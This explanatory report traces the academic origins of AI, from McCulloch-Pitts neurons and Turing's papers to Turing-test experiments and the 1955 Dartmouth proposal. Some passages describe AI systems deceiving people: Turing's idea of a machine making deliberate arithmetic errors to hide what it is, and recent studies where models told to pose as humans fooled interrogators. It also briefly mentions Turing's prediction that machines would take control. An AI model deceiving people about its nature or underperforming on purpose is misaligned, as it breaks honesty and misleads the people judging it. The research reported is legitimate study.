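# The academic origins of artificial intelligence, from Turing's 1950 test to the neural-network research behind deep learning

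## Neural models and computing machines before 1950

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of research that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as reasoning, recognising objects, using language and learning. It became a field of its own between about 1948 and 1986, largely through the work of university researchers. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950, and a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire gave the field its name in 1956. The first theorem-proving programs and the first machines that learned from examples also date from the 1950s. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh showed what networks with several layers of artificial neurons could learn. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, grew out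 of that work.

The research covered in this report rests on two ideas from before 1950. The first is that a single machine can carry out any calculation if it has the right instructions. The second is that a nerve cell is simple enough to describe with arithmetic, so a network of such cells might calculate too.

### The universal machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. The proof needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, so Turing described an imaginary machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under the scanner.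 Turing then showed that the rule table of any such machine can be written on the tape as a string of symbols, and that one *universal machine* can read the string and imitate the machine it describes. The universal machine can therefore perform a new task when given a new tape. A stored-program computer similarly holds instructions and data in its memory, so it can load, copy or change a program like any other data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Turing Machines* trace a line from this treatment of programs as data to the computer design of the mathematician John von Neumann, which later machines followed.

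Turing also argued that these machines can calculate anything a step-by-step procedure can. The American logician Alonzo Church had independently advanced an equivalent claim (Tamburrini, 1998, *Turing machines*).

### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1942 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, two researchers in Chicago, began to wonder whether the nervous system might be such a machine. McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist at the University of Illinois, had spent years at Yale tracing the connections between regions of the monkey brain. Pitts was a self-taught logician in his teens who went to seminars at the University of Chicago but never registered as a student. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) describes the group for mathematical biology at Chicago that made their collaboration possible. The physicist Nicolas Rashevsky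 led the group, with support from the university and the Rockefeller Foundation. Its members described nerves with differential equations. Pitts had done so too, but with McCulloch he turned to logic, and they published the result in the journal that Rashevsky had founded.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the all-or-none law of physiology, under which a nerve cell either fires a full impulse or does not fire at all. A statement in logic is either true or false, so the firing of a cell can stand for the truth of a statement. To simplify the model, they assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions through which other cells reach it) are active at nearly the same moment. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the synapse, which lets time advance in equal steps, that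 one active inhibitory synapse stops the cell from firing, and that the wiring of the network never changes.

In modern notation, let xᵢ be 1 if neuron i fired at the previous step and 0 if it did not. Let wᵢ be the number of excitatory synapses through which neuron i reaches the cell, and let θ (theta) be the threshold, the number of active synapses that the cell needs. If no inhibitory synapse is active, then

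output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

In McCulloch and Pitts's diagrams, the threshold is 2. A cell with two inputs computes OR (it fires if either input fires) when each input has two synapses on the cell, and AND (it fires only if both inputs fire) when each has one.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum with two synapses each | OR output | Sum with one synapse each | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
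| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An inhibitory synapse implements NOT. McCulloch and Pitts could use these pieces to build a network for any logical combination of events in the recent past, provided that the combination is false when every input is silent, because a cell of this kind cannot fire without input.

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their model with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. Suppose a cold receptor fires at step 0 and then stops. One intermediate neuron copies the signal at step 1. A second fires only if the copy was active and the receptor silent one step earlier, so it fires at step 2, and the neuron for heat fires at step 3. If the receptor fires at both steps 0 and 1, the receptor and the copy are active together at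 step 1, so the neuron for cold fires at step 2, before any warmth is felt.

Networks with loops can do more, because activity can circulate in a loop indefinitely and preserve a trace of events long past. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network with a tape and a scanner can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They called this "easily shown" and did not include a proof.

Real thresholds vary continuously and real networks learn, but McCulloch and Pitts denied that their formal equivalences explained either fact. Their paper does describe a way for a network to learn, in which a dormant connection starts working if it is active when the cell beyond it fires. But they included this only to prove that a fixed network with loops could behave the same way. Their networks could therefore compute a great deal, but only if someone worked out the wiring first.

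### Weights, layers and hidden units

Later researchers kept the sum and the threshold but let the numbers wᵢ take any value, including fractions and negative numbers. Such a number is called a *weight*, and it sets how strongly one artificial neuron, or *unit*, affects another. McCulloch and Pitts had already considered an inhibitory synapse that raises the threshold by one instead of blocking the cell outright, which is arithmetically the same as a weight of −1. They proved that networks with either type of inhibition can produce the same behavior, apart from differences in timing.

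Units often come in *layers*, each of which passes its outputs to the next. The input layer receives the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any unit in between is a *hidden unit*. The two intermediate neurons in the network for the heat illusion are hidden. An observer can record what touched the skin and what the person felt, but can't tell from those records what the two neurons should have done. This hardly matters when a network is wired by hand, but it is the central difficulty for a network that has to learn its own weights from examples, and researchers needed decades to find a practical solution.

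### Hebb's learning rule

A rule for changing the connections came from psychology. Donald Hebb taught at McGill University in Montreal, whose research fund paid for some of his experiments. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. Hebb put this in words only. The usual formula today is

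Δw = η · x_A · x_B

where x_A and x_B are the activities of the two cells, Δw is the change in the weight of the connection from A to B, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.6 if both cells fire and stays at 0.5 if either is silent.

Hebb wanted the rule for a theory of perception. If a person looks at the same thing repeatedly, the brain cells it excites strengthen their connections with one another until they form a *cell assembly*, a group that can keep itself active for perhaps half a second after the stimulus has gone. An assembly has many alternative pathways, so it can survive the loss of some of its cells. Hebb guessed that the contacts between cells grow larger with use, but admitted that no direct evidence supported this.

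The rule is incomplete as a method for training machines because it strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, whether or not the network's answer was right. In this simple form, it also can never reduce a weight. The methods that later trained layered networks instead adjust weights using the error in the output.

Hebb knew of the mathematical work by McCulloch, Pitts and Rashevsky's group. He saw promise in it but thought it had so far simplified the psychological problem "almost out of existence", a remark he did not mean as a criticism.

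### Cybernetics and the two approaches to AI

In the late 1940s many of these people met to discuss *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its main concept was feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences on the subject between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired them, and the participants included Pitts, von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) lists the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the sociologist Robert Merton among the participants at the second conference.

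AI research after 1950 divided roughly into two approaches. *Symbolic AI* represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with explicit rules. A symbolic program for identifying animals might contain the rule "if it has feathers, it is a bird", which a programmer can read and correct. *Connectionism* uses neural networks, whose knowledge lies in their weights, to build intelligence or try to explain it. A network that identifies birds has numerical weights instead of a written rule, and together they activate its "bird" output when the input comes from a bird. The 1943 paper is an ancestor of both approaches. Abraham points out that it combined a logical description of behaviour, which symbolic AI kept, with a network of idealised neurons, which connectionism kept. Individuals did not always keep to one approach either. Turing, whose machine manipulates symbols by rule, sketched trainable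 networks in 1948.

### Priority, demonstration and transmission

Because so many people worked on related ideas, several kinds of credit are possible, and much of the argument about the history of AI comes from confusing them. *Priority* is credit for being the first to state or publish an idea, *demonstration* is credit for showing what it can do, and *transmission* is credit for being the route by which later researchers learned of it and took it up.

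In astronomy, for example, the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître derived the law that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. He published it in 1927, in French, in a journal that few astronomers read. Two years later the American astronomer Edwin Hubble published measurements of galaxies that fitted such a law. Lemaître has priority, but Hubble has the better claim to demonstration. Hubble also has the better claim to transmission, because most astronomers learned of the law from his paper, and they called it Hubble's law for most of the twentieth century.

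Independent discovery of this sort is common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives familiar examples, including the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent applications at almost the same time. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that once scientists share the necessary knowledge and tools and enough of them are paying attention to a problem, somebody is very likely to solve it, and often several people do. In an earlier paper, quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton suggested that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need explaining.

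A list of 150 cases cannot establish that much, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and, as Merton conceded, nobody knows how many others worked on the same problems and failed. It does show that a second discoverer need not have copied the first. Church and Turing are one example from before 1950. Shannon's work and that of McCulloch and Pitts are another. In 1938, in work based on his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Claude Shannon showed that the logic of AND, OR and NOT describes circuits of electrical switches. Five years later, McCulloch and Pitts applied the same logic to neurons.

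Merton observed that published findings often go unread until someone else makes them again, and argued that repetition is useful because each new announcement gives the idea another chance to be noticed. In such cases the first author has priority but played no part in spreading the idea. Merton also offered a rule of thumb that biographies describing a scientist as indifferent to priority tend to show the scientist fighting over it a few pages later. One book, for example, quotes the neurosurgeon Harvey Cushing's description of the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to such matters, and some twenty pages later prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

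In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery carries the name of its original discoverer, and called this Stigler's law of eponymy. According to LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy*, he credited the idea to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. The law is partly a joke, but Hebb's rule fits it well. Hebb wrote that "the general idea is an old one" and claimed only to put it to new use, and McCulloch and Pitts had published a closely related idea six years earlier. Credit can also go to earlier, more famous researchers. Holme and Tsvetkova attribute the perceptron to McCulloch and Pitts, although the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised that learning machine in the late 1950s.

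Most of the work that turned these early ideas into modern AI took place as follows.

| Years | Places | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1952 | National Physical Laboratory near London; University of Manchester | Alan Turing | Papers on machine intelligence |
| 1955–1956 | Dartmouth College | John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester, Claude Shannon | The workshop and the name "artificial intelligence" |
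| 1955–1975 | Carnegie Institute of Technology (Carnegie Mellon from 1967); RAND Corporation | Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Cliff Shaw | The Logic Theorist and symbolic AI |
| 1957–1969 | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory; MIT | Frank Rosenblatt; Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert | The perceptron and the case against it |
| 1965–1982 | Kyiv; Tokyo; California Institute of Technology | Alexey Ivakhnenko; Shun-ichi Amari, Kunihiko Fukushima; John Hopfield | Multilayer and associative networks |
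| 1975–1990 | UC San Diego | David Rumelhart, James McClelland | Parallel distributed processing |
| 1982–1989 | Carnegie Mellon; Johns Hopkins University; UC San Diego | Geoffrey Hinton; Terrence Sejnowski; David Rumelhart, Ronald Williams | Boltzmann machines and backpropagation |
| From 1987 | Bell Labs; Toronto; Montreal | Yann LeCun; Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning |

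## Turing's papers on machine intelligence, 1948 to 1952

Turing wrote two main papers on machine intelligence. He finished "Intelligent Machinery" in the summer of 1948, but it remained unpublished until 1968, and few researchers knew of it before then. In October 1950 he published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the philosophy journal *Mind*, where he proposed what is now known as the Turing test.

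### "Intelligent Machinery" and the unorganised machines

In the late 1940s Turing was the chief architect of a planned computer at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory near London. His 1948 report was nominally an account of his research during a year's leave at Cambridge, but Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, show that it went well beyond that. Turing considered machines that solve problems by proving theorems, and suggested that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later made both ideas central to symbolic AI.

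The report also describes networks of simple units with random connections, which Turing called *unorganised machines*. In the basic version, the A-type, each unit has two inputs, which come from units chosen at random. A central clock makes all the units change state together. If a unit's inputs were x and y at the previous moment, each of them 0 or 1, its new state is

1 − xy

which is 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this function NAND (not-and), and a circuit of NAND units can compute any function of logic.

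An A-type network has nothing for a teacher to adjust, so in the B-type Turing put a switch into every connection. Each switch consists of three more units, two of which form a loop that holds a constant signal until something outside the loop changes it. When the switch is on, the connection reverses the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When it is off, the connection delivers 1 whatever signal it receives. Each unit in the original network can then behave in four ways.

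| Connection from x | Connection from y | New state of the unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | 1 if x or y is 1 |
| On | Off | 1 − (1 − x) · 1 | Same as x |
| Off | On | 1 − 1 · (1 − y) | Same as y |
| Off | Off | 1 − 1 · 1 | Always 0 |

A teacher trains the network by setting its switches until it does what the teacher wants. Turing called this "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He thought that a B-type network with enough units could "do any required job", and that the right settings could turn one into a universal machine with limited memory.

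Copeland and Proudfoot found that this is false for the network as Turing defined it. One function it can't compute is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. If x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 must lower the output from 1 to 0. But in the table, raising an input never lowers the output, and the same is true of any chain of such units. Copeland and Proudfoot fix this by putting two switches into each connection, so that the second reversal cancels the first and the units work as NAND units again.

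Turing also had no procedure for deciding which switches to change. He hoped to simulate both the network and various "teaching policies" on a computer, leave it running, and check its progress later, but in 1948 the only electronic stored-program computer in operation was a tiny prototype at Manchester. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, the year Turing died. Their network had variable weights, which training could change in small steps. The switches in Turing's B-type networks could only be on or off, so those networks could not improve gradually.

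Turing got somewhat further with reward and punishment. His P-type machine is a Turing machine without a tape, rather than a neural network, and its rule table has blanks. When it reaches a blank, it picks 0 or 1 at random and enters the number tentatively. A pleasure signal from the trainer makes all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them. In a simplified example from Copeland and Proudfoot, the machine has five states. To find its next state, it doubles its present state's number, adds the entry and takes the remainder on division by 5. If it is in state 4 and picks 0, it goes to state 3, since 8 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. If the trainer then signals pleasure, the machine will always go from state 4 to state 3.

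Working on paper, Turing trained a P-type machine with an external memory to act as a universal machine. He called the method "perhaps a little disappointing", because the trainer had to be clever and the process was not much like teaching a child.

Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, dismissed Turing's 1948 report as a "schoolboy essay". It drew little discussion even after it was published in 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot found no sign that Hebb, Frank Rosenblatt or the British network researchers of the 1950s knew of it, and David Rumelhart and James McClelland's group showed no awareness of it in its 1986 history of the field. Turing has a good claim to being the first to propose training a random network, but his report had almost no influence on the people who developed such networks.

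It is also uncertain how much McCulloch and Pitts influenced Turing. He did not mention them in the report, although he had read a 1945 paper by von Neumann that briefly cites their work. According to the logician Robin Gandy, Turing called McCulloch a charlatan after meeting him in 1949.

### The imitation game

In 1948 Turing moved to the University of Manchester, where the mathematician Max Newman had set up a computing laboratory with a grant from the Royal Society. There he wrote the paper for *Mind*. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought that an answer based on the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game:

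1. A man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) take part. C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
2. C asks them questions. They answer in writing, preferably through a teleprinter, so that their voices give nothing away.
3. A tries to make C choose wrongly. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.
4. C decides which of them is the man and which is the woman.
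5. A machine then takes the part of A, and the players repeat the game many times.

Turing now asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with the man. If men fooled interrogators in three games out of ten, a machine would have to do so about as often. The paper is unclear about whether the machine should still pretend to be a woman, because a man takes the part of B later on. Most later researchers have tested whether a machine can pass for a person of either sex.

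The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. The witness's answer, 105621, is too low by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

Turing used a written exchange to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He accepted that a machine might do badly at the game because it thought very differently from a person, so failure would be weak evidence that it could not think. Success would be stronger evidence, because people judge whether others think, or understand a subject, largely from what they say, and Turing wanted the same standard for machines.

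He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The Manchester computer could store about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of that. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the figures of five minutes and 70 per cent are part of this prediction, not the criterion for winning the game. Turing also expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

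No program had achieved this by the deadline. Turing was more cautious about a harder version of the test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he proposed that a jury of non-experts ask the questions, and said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

### Turing's replies to objections

Turing answered nine objections, of which three have mattered most since. The argument from consciousness came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that another person thinks. He wrote that people avoid this conclusion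 by a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. When the examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, it replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep up such answers. He conceded that consciousness is mysterious, but thought the question about the game could be answered without solving that mystery.

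The mathematical objection starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent logical system of sufficient power contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred a related result of his own about machines. Suppose an interrogator describes a second computer and asks the first whether the second will ever answer "yes". If the second is designed to answer "yes" only when the first answers "no", either answer from the first is wrong. Critics concluded that human minds can do something that machines can't. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and another might answer the same question correctly.

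Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought this was reasonable given the evidence she had, but he did not think it was true of every machine. Computers often surprised him, because a person who knows the rules does not immediately know all their consequences. He expected critics to answer that the creativity lay in his surprise and not in the machine. His better reply was that a machine could learn, and its teacher would then often not know what was going on inside it.

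Some of the other objections were religious or emotional. Others were that machines would never be able to do certain things, that nerves do not work in discrete steps, and that people do not follow a complete set of rules. Turing also considered telepathy, for which he thought the statistical evidence was "overwhelming", and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

### The child machine

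Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he did have a plan for programming a machine to play the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that some sixty programmers could write enough in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method. Since an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, he suggested programming a child's mind and teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

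Turing thought nobody could expect to design a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to correct it.

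Turing mentioned that he had already taught one such machine, the P-type machine of 1948, "a few things". His experience with it shows in his caution about reward and punishment. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed their number. A child who had to discover a long poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand instructions in a symbolic language as well. It might start with a complete system of logical inference. If the teacher said "Do your homework now", and the machine held that everything the teacher says is true, it would conclude that it should begin.

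The proposal combines built-in logic, which belongs to symbolic AI, with learning from experience, which is closer to connectionism. Later researchers mostly pursued the two separately. Turing suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English, and thought people should try both.

Turing continued the argument in public with "Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory", a lecture he gave to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951. He said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should then expect them to take control. The Turing Archive holds two versions of the lecture in *AMT/B/4*.

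### Block, Searle and their critics

Two later objections accept that a machine might win the game but deny that winning would show intelligence or understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose designers had written down every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn it looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but all the intelligence would belong to its designers.

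Such a machine could not be built in practice. If the interrogator chose each of ten remarks from only 1,000 sentences, the table would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries, far more than would fit into Turing's 10⁹ binary digits. Block knew this, but argued that because the machine is possible in principle, intelligence must depend on how a machine produces its answers and not only on what they are. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as the ability to pass the test. It is a much weaker argument against treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, because any machine that people could build would have to produce its answers in some other way.

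John Searle's 1980 objection applies to machines of any design. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and sends back answers that a native speaker could have written. The person has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

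The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that if the person memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, there would be no larger system left, and the person would still not understand. Defenders of the reply say the memorised program would form a second mind within the same head, which the person could not notice by introspection. The two sides' intuitions differ on whether this is plausible, and the thought experiment does not settle the matter.

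Turing's answer to Jefferson also applies here, because the only evidence that other people understand anything is how they behave. Searle replied that his argument concerns what understanding is, not how people recognise it in others. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, object that critics such as Block and Searle underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation requires. Their objection is a reasonable answer to the charge that a successful machine only mimics the surface of language, but Searle could accept that a machine was highly competent and still deny that it understood.

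### Modern Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at UC San Diego released the results of a three-party Turing test in 2025 and published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. They recruited 126 UC San Diego undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

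The AI systems included the large language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games the researchers gave the model only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether the interrogators could recognise a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

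| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real humans when it played a character. Turing's prediction required an error rate of only 30 per cent, which both models reached even without a character, about 25 years later than he predicted. Interrogators also chose wrongly 23 per cent of the time against ELIZA, a very simple program.

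Interrogators mostly made small talk, and they most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. They did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Jones, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, called the test "a game about lying for the models".

Five minutes may be too short for a fair test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) set no time limit and tested an earlier model, GPT-4. Only one participant mistook it for a human. Temtsin also ran the game with a man imitating a woman. Most researchers leave this out, although Turing's criterion depends on it. But when Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 also reached at least 50 per cent.

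Segersven and Henttonen also set no time limit, and their games, played in Finnish, lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. That is too few games to rule out a moderate ability to tell the human from the machine. Judges were wrong most often when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

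Software can detect differences between people and machines that human judges miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The human interrogators had correctly told the human from the machine in 55 per cent of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89 per cent.

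Researchers have also begun to make the game harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing.

### Turing's influence on the American founders

Popular histories often present American AI of the 1950s as a continuation of Turing's work. The strongest evidence for this concerns his 1936 paper on the universal machine. Copeland and Proudfoot quote McCulloch as saying in a public discussion in 1948 that he had started "at entirely the wrong angle" before he read the paper, and that he and Pitts thought they were treating the brain as a Turing machine. Turing also met Shannon in 1943, while doing war work at Bell Labs in New York, and the two talked about whether machines could think.

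Some of the founders knew the 1950 paper. Shannon and John McCarthy discussed the imitation game in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection they edited in 1956. They praised the game as a practical definition of thinking, but objected that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in a complete dictionary of responses. Block made essentially the same objection 25 years later. An American anthology reprinted the paper in 1956, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman put it at the front of *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 collection of AI research.

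There is much less evidence that the 1950 paper prompted their research. McCarthy became interested in intelligent machines in 1949, before it appeared, and did not think much about using computers to build them until 1955. He later credited Turing with first proposing the use of stored-program computers for AI, but Newell and Simon with the first continuous work. Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis was about intelligent machines but not about computers. Turing's unpublished 1948 report was even less likely to have reached them. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal does not include Turing among those it names as having worked on networks of neurons, who include McCulloch, Pitts, Farley and Clark.

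In a 1958 paper on computer chess, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw closely analysed one of Turing's programs. It was a set of rules for playing chess that Turing had published in 1953 and had tested by working out the moves by hand. By 1958 the three researchers' own first program, the Logic Theorist, had been proving theorems for about two years.

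## The Dartmouth workshop and the name "artificial intelligence", 1955 to 1956

The earliest known use of the term "artificial intelligence" is in a grant proposal dated 31 August 1955. Two academics, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College and Marvin Minsky of Harvard, wrote it with two industry researchers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for about ten researchers to work together at Dartmouth for two months in the summer of 1956. The foundation gave them a little over half the money they requested, and the meeting was much looser than they had planned.

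### Origins of the proposal

Shannon had employed McCarthy and Minsky at Bell Labs in the summer of 1952. Soon afterwards he and McCarthy began inviting papers for *Automata Studies*, their collection on abstract machines that move from state to state by fixed rules. McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 in Rochester's department at IBM, where he decided to work full time on machine intelligence, using computers. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled hearing of a successful RAND Corporation summer study on a defence topic. He thought that several people working full time for a summer might make similar progress on intelligent machines.

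Grace Solomonoff used the Rockefeller Foundation's files to reconstruct the planning of the workshop in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. In June 1955 McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research. The names that came up included John von Neumann, Donald Hebb and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Morison doubted that the foundation would pay for anything so visionary, but McCarthy still wrote the proposal with Minsky, Rochester and Shannon.

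### The conjecture and the seven problems

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that, in principle, people could describe learning and all the other features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. They offered no argument for this. They proposed to test it on seven problems:

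1. **Automatic computers.** Existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the authors thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.
2. **Language.** Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. Nobody had made this idea precise.
3. **Neuron nets.** How can a set of artificial neurons be arranged so that it forms concepts? The authors listed several groups with partial results and asked for more theory.
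4. **The size of a calculation.** A computer can solve some problems by trying every possible answer, but this quickly becomes impractical. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and each extra digit multiplies the number by ten. The authors wanted a way to measure how much work a problem requires.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself.
6. **Abstractions.** How can a machine form general ideas from what its sensors detect?
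7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking might be competent thinking with some randomness added, provided that intuition guides the randomness.

Each author also described his own plans. Shannon wanted to know how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and how much duplication a given level of reliability requires. For example, suppose a part gives the wrong answer once in 100 times. If three copies vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail. This has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000, if the failures are independent and the votes are counted correctly. Shannon also wanted to develop models of the brain alongside a series of artificial environments, starting with very simple ones and working up towards chess and mathematical proof.

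Minsky planned a machine that would learn by trial and error without having to try everything in the outside world. It would learn how its actions changed what it sensed and build an internal model of its environment. Given a problem, it would try out solutions in the model before acting, so that its actions would look clever to an observer. Minsky hoped to have a design nearly ready for programming by the summer of 1956. Judith Hertog, writing in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* in 2026, quotes his statement of this hope but attributes it to McCarthy.

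Rochester asked how a machine could be original. He borrowed the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that the brain builds small working models to predict the results of an action. If every reasonable action fails, the model must be slightly wrong, and the thinker has to change it in an unexpected way. Random changes might help, but only if they were controlled. Rochester expected that a program that executed a random instruction every 10,000 steps would soon produce chaos and then stop. He had already simulated networks of neurons on an IBM computer to test Hebb's theory of how the brain forms concepts. He revised details of the theory after the first experiments, but they gave him no method for solving problems that need originality.

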